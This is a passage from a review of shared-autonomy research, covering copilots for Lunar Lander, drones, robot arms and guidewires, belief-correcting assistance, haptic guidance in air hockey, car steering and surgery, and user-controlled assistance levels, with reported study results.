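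Eight people then played Lunar Lander with a game controller, either alone, with IDA, or with the same copilot always active. They did not know which condition they were in. The copilot is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to recover an expert's actions from versions with random noise added. When always active, it adds some noise to each of the pilot's commands and then removes it, which moves the command closer to what the expert would do.

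| Condition | Landed at the site | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

People rated IDA as easier than the always-active copilot and felt more in control with it. They also believed more strongly that their inputs affected the craft's path, about as strongly as they did when flying alone.

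This experiment comes closest of any in this line of work to testing the original argument on people. The copilot was the same in both assisted conditions, and people did better when it left more of their commands alone. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of feedback. The always-active copilot often landed in the wrong place or did not land at all, which suggests it misjudged where people wanted to go. That would lower the success rate even if their commands were just as good. The always-active copilot also altered each command only partway, so it did not always take the optimal action.

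Because it allowed greater freedom, IDA crashed more than twice as often as the always-active copilot, though it also landed at the right site far more often. That tradeoff is worthwhile in a game, but the operator of an expensive drone might prefer the always-active copilot, which crashes less but sometimes fails to land.

### Copilots trained in simulation for real machines

Training a copilot takes many attempts, which would wear out people and machines. So researchers train copilots in simulation, with simulated users, and then try them on real equipment.

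Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, trained an assistant with simulated pilots who varied in skill, speed, aggressiveness and willingness to follow it. The assistant averages its own velocity with the pilot's (λ = 0.5) and doesn't test whether the pilot's action is acceptable. Its task is harder than that of the 2018 drone copilot, which was given the position of the only pad, because it has to find several platforms with its cameras and infer which one the pilot wants.

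Twenty-eight people tried to land a real drone from a viewpoint that made distance hard to judge. Their success rate was 51.4 percent alone and 98.2 percent with the assistant. Participants at every level of experience flew better with the assistant than the most experienced did alone.

The same team's earlier study, *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020), found that assistance roughly tripled the success rate of 33 people landing a simulated drone. Each person made 16 assisted and 16 unassisted landings, and participants showed no significant improvement after the first 16. The session may have been too short for people to learn much, so the result is weak evidence about whether the assistant helps or hinders learning.

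Simulated pilots are useful only if they resemble real ones. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built a simulated pilot from less than five minutes of recordings of a person controlling a robot arm. It looks up commands recorded at arm positions similar to the current one and replays short sequences of them with some random variation. The copilot learns to add a small correction to each command, as in Schaff and Walter's design.

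The copilot's performance depended heavily on the simulated pilot used to train it. Sha and colleagues measured how much of a nut-tightening task the simulated pilot completed on average. It completed 16 percent without a copilot, 81 percent with a copilot trained on the replayed recordings, and only 2 percent with one trained on a neural network that imitated the recordings. A good copilot could also hinder a skilled pilot. In peg insertion, a near-expert simulated pilot's progress fell from 99 percent to 93 percent with a copilot.

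Sixteen people then used the copilot on a real robot arm for assembly tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance. Twelve beginners inserted pegs and fitted gears, and four experienced operators tightened nuts. The copilot raised success on all three tasks, by up to 30 percent for nuts, and people reported less workload and more satisfaction. It helped with fine movements that people find hard to make by remote control, such as steadying the gripper above the peg, and left the person to control the sequence of the task, including when to grasp the peg.

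The assisted movements also made better examples for training another robot. With equal numbers of successful gear demonstrations, a robot trained on assisted ones inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, while a robot trained on unassisted ones never did. This result reflects the quality of the team's movements, not the operators' own skill. Sha and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes people behave the same way with a copilot as without one, which was not true of the drone pilots who let go of the keys.

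Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*. They trained an AI in simulation to steer a guidewire through blood vessels towards the brain, the route doctors use to remove a clot after a stroke. Eleven clinicians and two medical students then steered a real wire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's vessels. They could rotate the wire and push it forward, and the AI could take over one or both controls.

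| Who controlled the wire | Success |
|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 100% |
| Person, through the robot | 95% |
| AI rotated, person pushed | 92–97% |
| Person rotated, AI pushed | 38% |
| AI did both on a fixed section of the route | 92% |
| AI did both while the person held a button | 97% |
| AI alone | 23% |

The AI alone had succeeded 81 percent of the time in simulation. Sharing control made up for most of its failures on the real wire, but gave little advantage over using the robot without AI. Assistance did not significantly change the time taken or the number of wrong turns. The players with IDA had much more to gain, since they landed only 14 percent of the time alone. People who already succeed 95 percent of the time have little use for a copilot unless it saves effort. Clinicians tended to report the lowest workload when the AI handled both controls for part of the route, but no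 difference between any two modes was statistically significant.

Which control the AI had also mattered. When the AI pushed the wire, it could trap the wire in the wrong branch, but when it only rotated the wire, the person could wait until the tip pointed the right way before pushing.

With the button, people chose when to use the AI, and they mostly turned it on at the start of the route. When the target was the external carotid artery, they often took back control inside the internal carotid, the wrong branch. The AI alone never recovered from a wrong turn, so these interventions probably explain much of the difference between its 23 percent and the team's 97 percent.

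## A copilot that corrects for the pilot's mistaken beliefs about the controls

A pilot wants to move a craft one metre to the left. She presses the key fully because she thinks a full press moves the craft one metre, but it really moves it two. The copilot in the previous case would judge this command by its value for landing. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a copilot that instead infers that she expected to move one metre and executes half a press.

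Of the ten cases, this one comes closest to simply carrying out the intended action. Reddy and colleagues define the intended action as the one the user would have taken with perfect knowledge of how the machine responds. While it is helping, the copilot needs an accurate model of the pilot's mistake but does not need to know her goal. The model can go out of date as she learns.

### Inferring what the pilot believes

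A machine's *dynamics* are the rules for how each action changes its state. Engineers can learn the real dynamics from records of what the machine did after each action. Those records do not show what the pilot expected, so the copilot has to use the commands she chose to infer what she believes the dynamics are.

The method infers the pilot's beliefs about the controls from training tasks whose goals are known. It assumes she is noisily rational, but it calculates the value of each action from what she believes the dynamics to be instead of the real dynamics. It then searches for the beliefs that make her recorded commands most probable.

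Suppose the target is one metre away and she can choose a half press or a full press. Let the value of a press be minus the remaining distance to the target, in metres, and let β be 1. If she knows how the controls work, she expects a full press to overshoot by a metre and chooses it only 27 percent of the time. If she believes that a full press moves the craft one metre, she expects a half press to fall short and chooses the full press 62 percent of the time. A full press is 2.3 times as probable under the false belief as under the true one, and three in a row are about 12 times as probable.

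In a longer task, the value of a command also depends on what the pilot expects to do next. The method therefore requires, for every state and action, that:

value of an action = expected reward + discounted value of the state the pilot expects to reach

Each training task has its own rewards and so its own values, but all the tasks share one set of beliefs. The program adjusts the values and the beliefs together and incurs a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation differ.

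### Why one training task is not enough

Several beliefs about the controls can explain the same commands. If the pilot has only flown to one target, her commands fit the belief that every key takes her straight there. Assuming her beliefs stay the same when she flies to several targets, that belief cannot explain why she presses left for one and right for another.

Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to effects that are possible in reality:

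believed probability of a next state = sum over actions of (probability that she intends the action × real probability that the action leads to that state)

Under this restriction, the copilot only has to learn which action the pilot intends when she enters each command. It doesn't have to consider that she might expect a key to carry her across the whole map. The restriction does not suit a pilot who expects something no control can do, such as stopping a moving craft instantly.

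Knowing the goals of the training tasks is also important, because a pilot who repeatedly lands to the left of the flags may be misjudging the thrusters or may want to land there. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the pilot's beliefs without knowing the goals was usually too difficult in practice.

### Matching the effect she expected

Once the copilot has a model of her beliefs, it chooses the action as follows:

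executed action = the action *a* that minimises D(believed effect of the command ‖ real effect of *a*)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are identical. In words, the copilot predicts what the pilot thinks her command will do, then executes the action that is most likely to do that in reality. For example, if the craft responds slightly unpredictably:

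| | Stays put | Moves 1 metre | Moves 2 metres | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she expects from a full press | 10% | 80% | 10% | – |
| Real effect of a half press | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Real effect of a full press | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1.46 |

The copilot executes the half press. If her beliefs were correct, the full press would have a divergence of zero, and the copilot would leave it unchanged.

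The formula contains no goal or reward. Unlike the tolerance copilot, this one can therefore help with a new task on the same machine once it has a model of the pilot's beliefs and a good model of the real dynamics.

However, the formula matches only the next state, so it does not always produce the intended action as Reddy and colleagues define it. Suppose the target is two metres away and the pilot plans two full presses. The copilot turns each into a half press, so her plan works as she imagined and she arrives in two steps. If she had understood the controls, she would have pressed fully once and arrived in one step.

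### Simulated users with known misconceptions

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set and then compare with what the method inferred. One set of users moved around a grid of 49 squares with the meanings of the four direction keys scrambled. The scrambling was the same everywhere for some users, while for others it varied from square to square, so "left" might mean down in one part of the grid and right in another.

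The method recovered the beliefs much more accurately when the scrambling was the same everywhere, and accuracy rose with the number of training tasks. Restricting beliefs to possible effects helped with consistent scrambling but had mixed results when the scrambling varied. The method had 1,000 demonstrations per task, far more than a real user would want to give.

A second simulation involved a more natural mistake. The user moved an object with arrow keys that changed its speed, but believed the object had no inertia and the keys set its speed directly. Psychologists have found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Without the copilot, the user swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method correctly inferred the mistaken belief, and with the copilot's help the user tended to go straight to the target.

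### Twelve players in Lunar Lander

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the previous case. After 9 to 18 practice games, they played 45 games alone and 45 with the copilot, and the order of the two conditions varied between players. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks.

The copilot represented the players' beliefs as a mixture of 100 random versions of the game's physics. The game's speed mattered far more than the other settings. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and a slower game would also have weaker forces on the craft. This fits the way they often crashed into the ground, as though they underestimated gravity.

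With the copilot, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft's average speed fell by 30 percent. Players also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Alone | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
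| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". The last two rows are the most relevant to the choice between the command and the intended action. People playing alone mostly disagreed that the game carried out their intended actions, even though it executed every command exactly. They mostly agreed when the copilot changed their commands. Overriding these players' commands could therefore increase their feeling that the craft did what they meant. The ratings for crashing and landing suggest that the game remained difficult even with help.

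Reddy and colleagues also report that players performed 84 actions per minute with the copilot and 18 without it. They consider this one of the main benefits, because switching quickly between thrusters helps keep the craft steady. The higher rate also suggests that players stayed engaged, unlike the drone pilots who let go of the controls. But the paper does not make clear whether the figure counts key presses or the actions the craft executed. If it counts executed actions, the copilot may have produced some of the increase.

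The study does not show how much the players gained from a model of their own beliefs. Half of them played with the copilot first and had no unassisted games to train it on, so the researchers trained each player's copilot on unassisted games by earlier participants. They later fitted a model to each player's own games and confirmed that it matched the earlier one. The players therefore all seem to have made a similar mistake and received a similar correction. A copilot that simply softened every command might have worked as well, but the study did not test one.

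### False beliefs or slow reactions

A player with slow reactions may also play as if the game were slower than it is. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), asked whether bad actions might come from choosing under time pressure instead of from false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simplified version because planning with the real one takes too much mental effort.

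The copilot can help in either case, as long as the model predicts what people are trying to do. The cause matters more in choosing other kinds of help. Explaining the controls could correct a false belief but would do little for someone who understands them and cannot react in time.

An experiment without time pressure gives better evidence that beliefs about dynamics change what people tell a machine to do. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people to help plan routes for an elf who had to fetch a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the results.

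The instructions changed how likely people thought the elf was to slip, and this changed which routes they preferred, how they corrected planned routes and when they stopped the elf to make it replan. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of feedback. Beliefs about slipping accounted for only part of the effect, so some participants may have responded to the instructions in other ways.

Shaheen and colleagues warn that a machine that ignores a person's false beliefs may mistake them for preferences. If someone avoids a safe shortcut because she thinks it is dangerous, the machine may infer that she likes long routes. This supports the premise of the belief-correcting copilot. However, planning an elf's route is much less demanding than flying a spacecraft, and the researchers supplied the beliefs.

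### Bad plans and slips

Correcting for a pilot's mistaken beliefs about the controls does not correct her plan. Suppose she wants to move one metre to the left, where there is a rock she has not noticed. She presses fully, believing this will move her one metre. The copilot instead executes the half press that actually will, and she hits the rock. A copilot with a low tolerance would block this command if it had learned that hitting rocks is bad. The belief-correcting copilot would not block it, because it does not calculate whether an action is good.

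The copilot also cannot correct an occasional slip. If the pilot means to press left but accidentally presses right, the copilot works out what she would expect from pressing right and does that. It can learn to compensate for a mistake only if she makes it consistently. A designer could add a separate safety check, but the copilot would then need some measure of which outcomes are bad.

### When the pilot learns

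The method assumes that the pilot's beliefs stay the same. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a machine but still find it difficult. It is less plausible for a beginner, and a copilot with an outdated model of her beliefs can hinder her. Suppose she practises alone and learns that a full press moves the craft two metres. She now enters a half press to move one metre. The copilot still assumes that she expects half a metre, so it executes a quarter press and the craft moves only half a metre.

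The copilot may also prevent this learning. While it is on, a full press moves the craft one metre, just as she believes, so she sees no evidence that she is wrong. If she later flies without the copilot, she will probably overshoot, though this is an argument rather than an experimental finding. The players' higher ratings for improvement and for understanding the physics do not show whether it is true, because the copilot had altered how the game they were rating responded. Some players flew alone after their assisted games, but Reddy and colleagues do not report whether they flew worse than those who had started alone.

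How much this matters depends on whether the person will ever need to manage without help. In *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), Reddy names brain-computer interfaces as the most promising future use for such methods. Someone who controls a prosthetic arm through a brain implant may never use it without software that interprets the signals, so they may not need to learn how the arm would respond without that software.

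Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, took the opposite approach and used assistance to change the person's beliefs. Their robot predicts how what a person sees will change their understanding, and chooses movements that should make that understanding more accurate. It is also penalized for departing from the person's commands, which gives it an incentive to stop intervening once the person understands the machine.

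Ten people guided a robot arm around four points on a table by moving a finger in front of a webcam. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift in one direction. In one condition, people practised without help. In the other, the robot averaged its own movements with their commands (λ = 0.5), and at first it exaggerated the drift to make it easier to notice. For the pilot in the opening example, similar teaching might at first make a full press move the craft three metres, so that she would quickly realise she was pressing too hard.

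People's commands were significantly closer to optimal when the robot taught them than when they practiced unaided, but they did not feel that they had improved more or understood the arm better. Tian and colleagues suggest that sessions of about a minute were too short for people to notice. The researchers measured the commands while the robot was still teaching, so the experiment does not show how well people controlled the arm once the help stopped.

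### Changing what the person sees or knows

An assistant can also respond to a false belief without altering any commands. In another Lunar Lander experiment with 12 people, Reddy changed the display instead. The assistant inferred that players underestimated the craft's tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator by an amount that varied from player to player. Players kept the craft significantly more level with the altered display. Practice could explain some of the gain because they always played without the altered display first, but their performance had been fairly constant until the display changed. This method leaves people in control of their actions but shows them an inaccurate tilt reading.

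Two recent systems address mistaken beliefs about where things are. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) presents a robot that estimates which objects a person is mistaken about and tells them about the ones relevant to their task. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) steps in only when a false belief is blocking the person's progress. If someone can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. Neither system deals with beliefs about controls, but a copilot could similarly tell the pilot that a full press moves the craft two metres. The pilot would then have to adjust her own commands, which is harder in a fast game than in a kitchen.

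## An air hockey game that compares guidance toward the player's own move and toward the best move

*Optimal Action-based or User Prediction-based Haptic Guidance* (Moon and Seo, 2021) compared guidance towards the best move with guidance towards the move that a model predicted the player would make. None of the copilot experiments gave the same people both kinds of guidance. In a virtual air hockey game, a motorised handle pushed each player's hand towards one of these moves or a combination of the two. All three kinds of guidance helped players win, and win rates did not differ significantly between them. But players found guidance towards the best move less natural and less comfortable. Studies of steering and surgical robots suggest that this dislike depends partly on how much choice a task leaves to the person.

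### A push that the player can resist

*Haptic guidance* is help that a person feels as a force on the controls. In Moon and Seo's game, the player's paddle always followed the position of a handle. Motors could push the handle, but a player who disagreed with the guidance could push back harder.

This assistant pushes on the player's hand as she enters a command, and the game executes that command exactly, so the assistant never overrides her. She can feel the direction and strength of the help and decide how much of it to accept. But this makes her commands weaker evidence of what she intended. If the paddle moves left, she may have chosen to go left, or she may just not have resisted a push.

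Air hockey suits the comparison because there are several good ways to play it. A player can shoot straight at the goal or bounce the puck off a wall. In defence, she can press the opponent near the halfway line or wait in front of her own goal.

### Two targets for the hand

For each kind of guidance, Moon and Seo trained a neural network that receives the positions and velocities of the puck and both paddles. It outputs a target position for the player's paddle and a measure of its own uncertainty. The handle then behaves as if a spring connected it to the target:

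force = stiffness × (target position − hand position)

The software caps the force for safety. It also calculates the target from where the puck and paddles will be a moment later, because people take time to react.

The network for the best move learned through self-play. It started against an opponent that moved at random, then trained for 100 generations against earlier versions of itself. Its "best" move is therefore best if the program also makes the next move, and a human player may be unable to finish a shot that the program would start.

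Moon and Seo trained the network that predicts the player's move on recordings of nine people playing without guidance. They used *meta-learning*, which searches for network settings that can be adapted to a new person with little data. Each participant in the main experiment first played one game without guidance, and the researchers used data from that game to adapt the network to that player.

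This network aims at the average of the moves it predicts for the situation, so an accidental jerk of the hand should have little effect on the target, and the guidance may be closer to the player's intended action than her command is. However, it will also preserve her habitual mistakes, such as always leaving the left side of her goal open. The copilot that corrected false beliefs was better at correcting habitual mistakes than accidental ones.

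Both kinds of guidance become weaker when the network is unsure. The player feels the full force below a lower threshold of uncertainty and none above an upper threshold, and the force decreases linearly between them. If the thresholds were 0.1 and 0.5, for example, an uncertainty of 0.2 would leave 75 percent of the force. During the experiment, this rule left an average of 60 percent of the force towards the best move and 75 percent towards the predicted move.

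### Combining the two pushes

The simplest combination is the average of the two forces but, as with two routes around a bottle, the average may be neither a good move nor the one the player wants. Moon and Seo therefore multiplied the average by a weight that depends on φ, the angle between the two pushes:

combined push = average of the two pushes × cos²(φ/2)

Suppose each push has a strength of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple.

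| Angle between the pushes | Average | Weight | Combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 N | 1 | 2 N |
| 90° | 1.41 N | 0.5 | 0.71 N |
| 180° | 0 N | 0 | 0 N |

When the pushes are in opposite directions, the weight of 0 makes a difference only if they are unequal, because equal forces would cancel out anyway. For example, a push of 3 newtons to the left and one of 1 newton to the right average to 1 newton to the left. The weight of 0 removes this remaining force, so the player decides alone.

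Zhou and colleagues also used an angle to set their robot arm's share of control, but they measured it between the robot's movement and the person's actual command. Moon and Seo compared the best move with the player's predicted move, so the player got strong help only when the predicted move was also a good one. The weight averaged 0.515 during play, so the two pushes often pointed in quite different directions.

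### Twenty players and nine conditions

Twenty people aged 21 to 30 played one game under each of nine conditions, in varying order. One condition had no guidance. The others were two versions of best-move guidance, three of predicted-move guidance and three of the combination, which let Moon and Seo test each refinement. A game lasted seven to ten rounds, and a round ended when someone scored. After each game, players rated the guidance on seven-point scales. The comparison between the three kinds used the most refined version of each, with these results:

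| Measure | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|
| Win rate | All three kinds of guidance higher than none |
| Speed of shots | Combined higher than none and than best-move |
| Share of shots blocked | Best-move higher than none |
| Helpfulness | Predicted-move and combined higher than none |
| Naturalness | None higher than best-move and predicted-move; predicted-move and combined higher than best-move |
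| Controllability | None, predicted-move and combined all higher than best-move |
| Comfort | Predicted-move and combined higher than best-move |

Playing without guidance scored highest on naturalness and controllability, but its lead over the combination was not significant on either scale.

The players' comments help to explain the ratings. Six said that best-move guidance helped them defend their goal, where there is often only one place to be. In attack, five complained that it "over-asserted its intention". One wanted to wait while the puck was at the other end, but the handle kept moving from side to side to follow it. Eight players said that predicted-move guidance helped them in the direction they were already moving. But when one player tried to stop in front of the puck, the push carried the paddle into it.

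The combination seems to have kept much of what players liked about each kind of guidance. Six players said that it helped them defend, and one said it followed the puck but let them choose when to attack. Players rated the final, weighted version as more helpful, natural, controllable and comfortable than a plain average of the two pushes, and they hit faster shots with it.

Adapting the predictions to each player also seems to help. People won significantly more often when the assistant adapted its predictions to them and pushed less when those predictions were uncertain than when it used one model for everyone and always pushed at full strength.

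The similar win rates do not prove that the kinds of guidance are equally effective. In a game of seven to ten rounds, one goal changes the win rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, so a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The participants also did not play another game alone at the end, so the study does not show whether practice with guidance improved their play. The later case on racing and parking examines that question.

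### Better-aimed pushes or smaller ones

Moon and Seo also measured *disagreement*, which is the part of the push, in newtons, that points directly against the movement of the player's hand. Suppose the handle pushes right with a force of 2 newtons. If the hand moves left, the disagreement is 2 newtons. If it moves in a direction 60 degrees away from straight left, the disagreement is 1 newton. If it moves right, or at a right angle to the push, the disagreement is zero.

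The combination produced significantly less disagreement than either of the other two. But part of this result follows from the formula. Halving every push would halve the disagreement even if the player moved the same way, and the combination's weight removed almost half the force on average. The lower figure therefore does not show that the combined pushes were better aimed.

The measure can also miss disagreement that players feel. It is zero if a player holds her hand still against a push, because there is no movement. It is also zero if she wants to wait but lets the handle drag her along, because her hand moves with the push. This may be one reason why measured disagreement did not differ significantly between best-move and predicted-move guidance, although players clearly preferred predicted-move guidance.

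Players may also have disliked best-move guidance partly because it pushed harder. A spring pulls harder the farther the hand is from the target, and the predicted move is probably closer to where the hand is already going than the best move is. *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation* (Boulay, Vulliez and Daney, 2026) proposed the size of the guiding force as a measure of discomfort and distrust, and found that it correlated with people's comfort and trust scores. A test with equal average forces would separate the effect of force from the effect of direction.

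Boulay and colleagues compared three ways of setting the force. Their participants steered a robot arm along a shelf in a model of an indoor farm and photographed plants, with and without obstacles in the way. A *spring-damper* pulls towards a set path in proportion to the distance from it. A *guiding tube* does nothing until the arm is 8 centimetres from the path, then pushes back firmly. A *potential field* attracts the arm to the plant and repels it from obstacles. With the settings in the experiment, and ignoring the damping that steadies quick movements, the two path-based methods produced these forces:

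| Distance from the path | Spring-damper | Guiding tube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 6 N | 0 N |
| 2 cm | 12 N (the device's maximum) | 0 N |
| 8.5 cm | 12 N | 10 N |

Like the earlier copilot's tolerance, the tube lets the user do as she likes within a margin. But more freedom was not always better. Among the 20 people with complete data, no method was the favourite in every scene. The spring-damper worked best among many obstacles, the potential field worked best in open space but was risky near obstacles, and the tube was a compromise between the two.

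Force can also tell people what the robot is about to do. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, made a robot arm respond more sluggishly or more readily depending on the direction of the user's command. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the resistance is:

resistance = d₁ − d₂ × cos(angle between the user's direction and the robot's)

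With d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.5, for example, the resistance is 0.5 in the robot's preferred direction, 1 at a right angle to it and 1.5 in the opposite direction. When the robot becomes confident, it switches from resisting to helping, most strongly in its preferred direction. In user studies of grasping tasks, this method improved performance, agreement between person and robot, and people's ratings, compared with both direct control and ordinary shared autonomy. A clearer signal may therefore reduce conflict even if the robot doesn't predict the user any better.

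### Personal paths through a curve

Car designers face the same choice when a steering wheel guides the driver through a bend. Every driver takes a slightly different path, and many dislike being pulled off it. *Modelling Individual Driver Trajectories to Personalise Haptic Shared Steering Control in Curves* (Barendswaard, 2021) cites a finding that 61 percent of drivers sometimes switch off their car's assistance and only 21 percent find it helpful. The experiments only partly support guiding drivers along their own paths as a remedy.

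One difficulty is that people change their path once they feel the guidance. In *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control* (De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues, 2016), 12 people repeated a movement task with guidance along either the centre line or a path based on their own unassisted movements. The personal path reduced conflicts between the person and the guidance but did not eliminate them, because people moved differently than they had without guidance. Updating the guidance after each attempt reduced conflicts whichever path it started from.

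A personal path may also be little better than a typical human one. In *Reducing conflicts in haptic shared control during curve negotiation* (Scholtens, 2018), 16 people drove a simulator with guidance based on their own steering and with guidance based on the average driver's. They rated the personal guidance only marginally higher for usefulness and satisfaction, but it was the only kind they rated above both driving without guidance and conventional guidance along the centre line.

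Ghys (2020), in *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*, added a path that cut across the curve. This path was better by an engineering measure, because it reduces sideways acceleration and leaves more time before the car would cross the edge of the lane. Ghys first recorded 85 people driving unassisted at a fixed 80 kilometres per hour. About eight weeks later, 16 drivers with the most common style and 16 who naturally cut curves returned to try guidance along their own recorded path, the average path of each group and the centre line.

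Drivers' own paths led to the least conflict overall, though the average path of their group did just as well for some drivers, whose natural line was already close to the average or who were willing to follow the guidance. The efficient path did badly. On a scale from −2 to 2, drivers with the common style gave it a median satisfaction score of −0.42, compared with 0.95 for their own path and 0.88 for the centre line. Even the curve cutters gave it only 0.56, although differences between the paths were not significant in their group.

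The good score for the centre line is surprising because none of the 85 people naturally drove along it. People can evidently accept a path that is neither their own nor the most efficient, as long as it does not feel too aggressive. The result also contradicted Ghys's simulations, in which a simulated driver resisted an efficient path less than an inefficient one.

Some people followed the efficient path despite disliking it. When they were guided along it, seven or eight of the 16 drivers with the common style, depending on the strength of the support, drove in a way that Ghys classified as efficient. Ghys concludes that they adopted a better driving style. But Ghys recorded these paths while the guidance was still on, so the drivers may only have been giving way to it.

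### Why drivers may prefer more help

Drivers in these studies usually preferred strong steering support to gentle support, which is evidence against the idea that players liked the combination because it pushed less. Drivers may prefer strong support because of how the newer steering systems divide the force. One part turns the wheel for the coming curve before the car has drifted off the path. The other pushes the car back after it has drifted, which drivers tend to experience as a punishment.

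*A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* reports that a system with both parts had 2.3 times fewer conflicts than an older design and required 3.2 times less force from the driver. Ghys varied only the anticipatory part, comparing a setting of 0.5, intended as an equal share between driver and system, with one of 0.92. The higher setting reduced conflict by up to 87 percent and generally received better ratings. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* also found that acceptance rose with anticipatory support, up to a setting of 1, while conflict fell by 70 percent and steering effort by 81 percent.

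Ghys's study found an exception. When the guidance followed the efficient path, drivers with the common style found the weaker setting more acceptable. People seem to welcome strong help only when it takes them where they already want to go. That interpretation fits the air hockey results better than a simple rule that assistants should push less.

Ghys also found that conflict, like disagreement in air hockey, does not reliably show what people dislike. The study counted a conflict whenever the driver and the system turned the wheel in opposite directions and the driver's force was large enough to notice. In some right-hand curves, drivers had a lot of conflict with guidance they rated among the best. They were probably making small corrections to the anticipatory force, which did not bother them.

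### Surgical guidance with only one good path

Best-move guidance should cause less conflict when everyone wants to make the same move. Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026) tested such a task in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, with 20 volunteers whose experience of remote control varied. The volunteers used a small haptic device and a simulated surgical robot to guide a ring along a bent wire without touching it. The guidance pulled their hand towards the wire's path without predicting their next movement.

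*Linear guidance* increased steadily with distance from the path. *Progressive guidance* was half as strong close to the path, then rose more steeply to the same maximum of 1.2 newtons.

| | No guidance | Linear | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contacts with the wire | 31.9 | 20.9 | 24.4 |
| Average time | 96.3 s | 75.0 s | 84.3 s |
| Median rating of "full control", from −3 to 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

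Linear guidance significantly reduced both contacts and time. The improvements with progressive guidance were not significant. Varga and colleagues think this may be because the changing stiffness required more mental effort. But they compared each kind only with no guidance, so the study does not show that linear guidance is better than progressive guidance.

The ratings of control are the reverse of those in air hockey, where players felt most in control without guidance. The differences in the wire task were not significant, so they are weak evidence, but they are plausible. Someone trying to follow a wire has no alternative strategy for the guidance to interfere with, and a steadier hand may make her feel more in control.

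The participants also saw the wire on a flat screen, without the depth surgeons see on a stereoscopic console, so they may have relied on the forces more than a surgeon would. Varga and colleagues caution that following a wire does not test surgical skill. Anatomy varies from patient to patient, and a surgeon may have good reason to leave the path the software has calculated.

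## A robot arm whose user sets how much it helps

In most of the cases so far, a designer or the machine decides how much help to give, but Collier and colleagues let the user decide. They had 24 people steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick and turn a dial whenever they wanted to change the robot share λ. More help shortened the arm's path but weakened people's sense of agency. In about half of the grasps, people kept the share near the middle, where the dial started. Studies have often found that people with disabilities prefer manual control to faster automation. Some of this evidence is weaker than later papers suggest, and the same users may want more help when tired, ill or unable to see what the gripper is doing.

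### Comparing the expected movement with the actual one

The robot in this study did not have to guess which object the person had to grasp, so its share of control did not depend on confidence in a guess, unlike in the blending design. The robot proposed a straight line to a point just in front of the object, and λ determined how closely the arm followed that line instead of the joystick's direction. The joystick still set the speed, except very close to the object. At λ = 1, the person no longer controlled the arm's direction, but the arm still moved only while she pushed the stick.

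Collier and colleagues explain the sense of agency with the *comparator account*. When a person acts, she predicts the result and compares it with what happens. If she notices a mismatch, she feels less in control. They assume that people expect the arm to follow the joystick whatever the value of λ, so they propose the angle between the command and the executed movement as a live measure of this mismatch. A robot can calculate this angle many times a second without questioning the user.

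Suppose a user pushes forward, and the robot proposes a movement of the same speed in a different direction. The angle depends on both the robot's share and how far its direction is from hers:

| Robot share λ | Angle if the robot's direction is 90° from hers | Angle if it is 30° from hers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18° | 7° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 15° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 23° |
| 1 | 90° | 30° |

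A robot with a share of 0.75 can therefore disturb her less than one with a share of 0.5, if it proposes something close to what she is already doing.

In the experiment, larger angles tended to go with low agency ratings. But the comparator account concerns the immediate feeling of control, while a questionnaire measures a considered judgment. Collier and colleagues caution that the angle may reflect only that feeling, yet they tested it only against questionnaire answers.

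The angle also measures how far a movement departs from the user's command, and a movement can do that without departing from what the user expected. The Lunar Lander players who misunderstood the controls felt that the game carried out their intended actions better when a copilot changed their commands. The comparator account can explain this, because the craft's movement was closer to what they expected. Using the angle would mean counting each of those corrections as a loss of agency, so the measure suits only users who know what their commands do.

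### Agency under fixed shares

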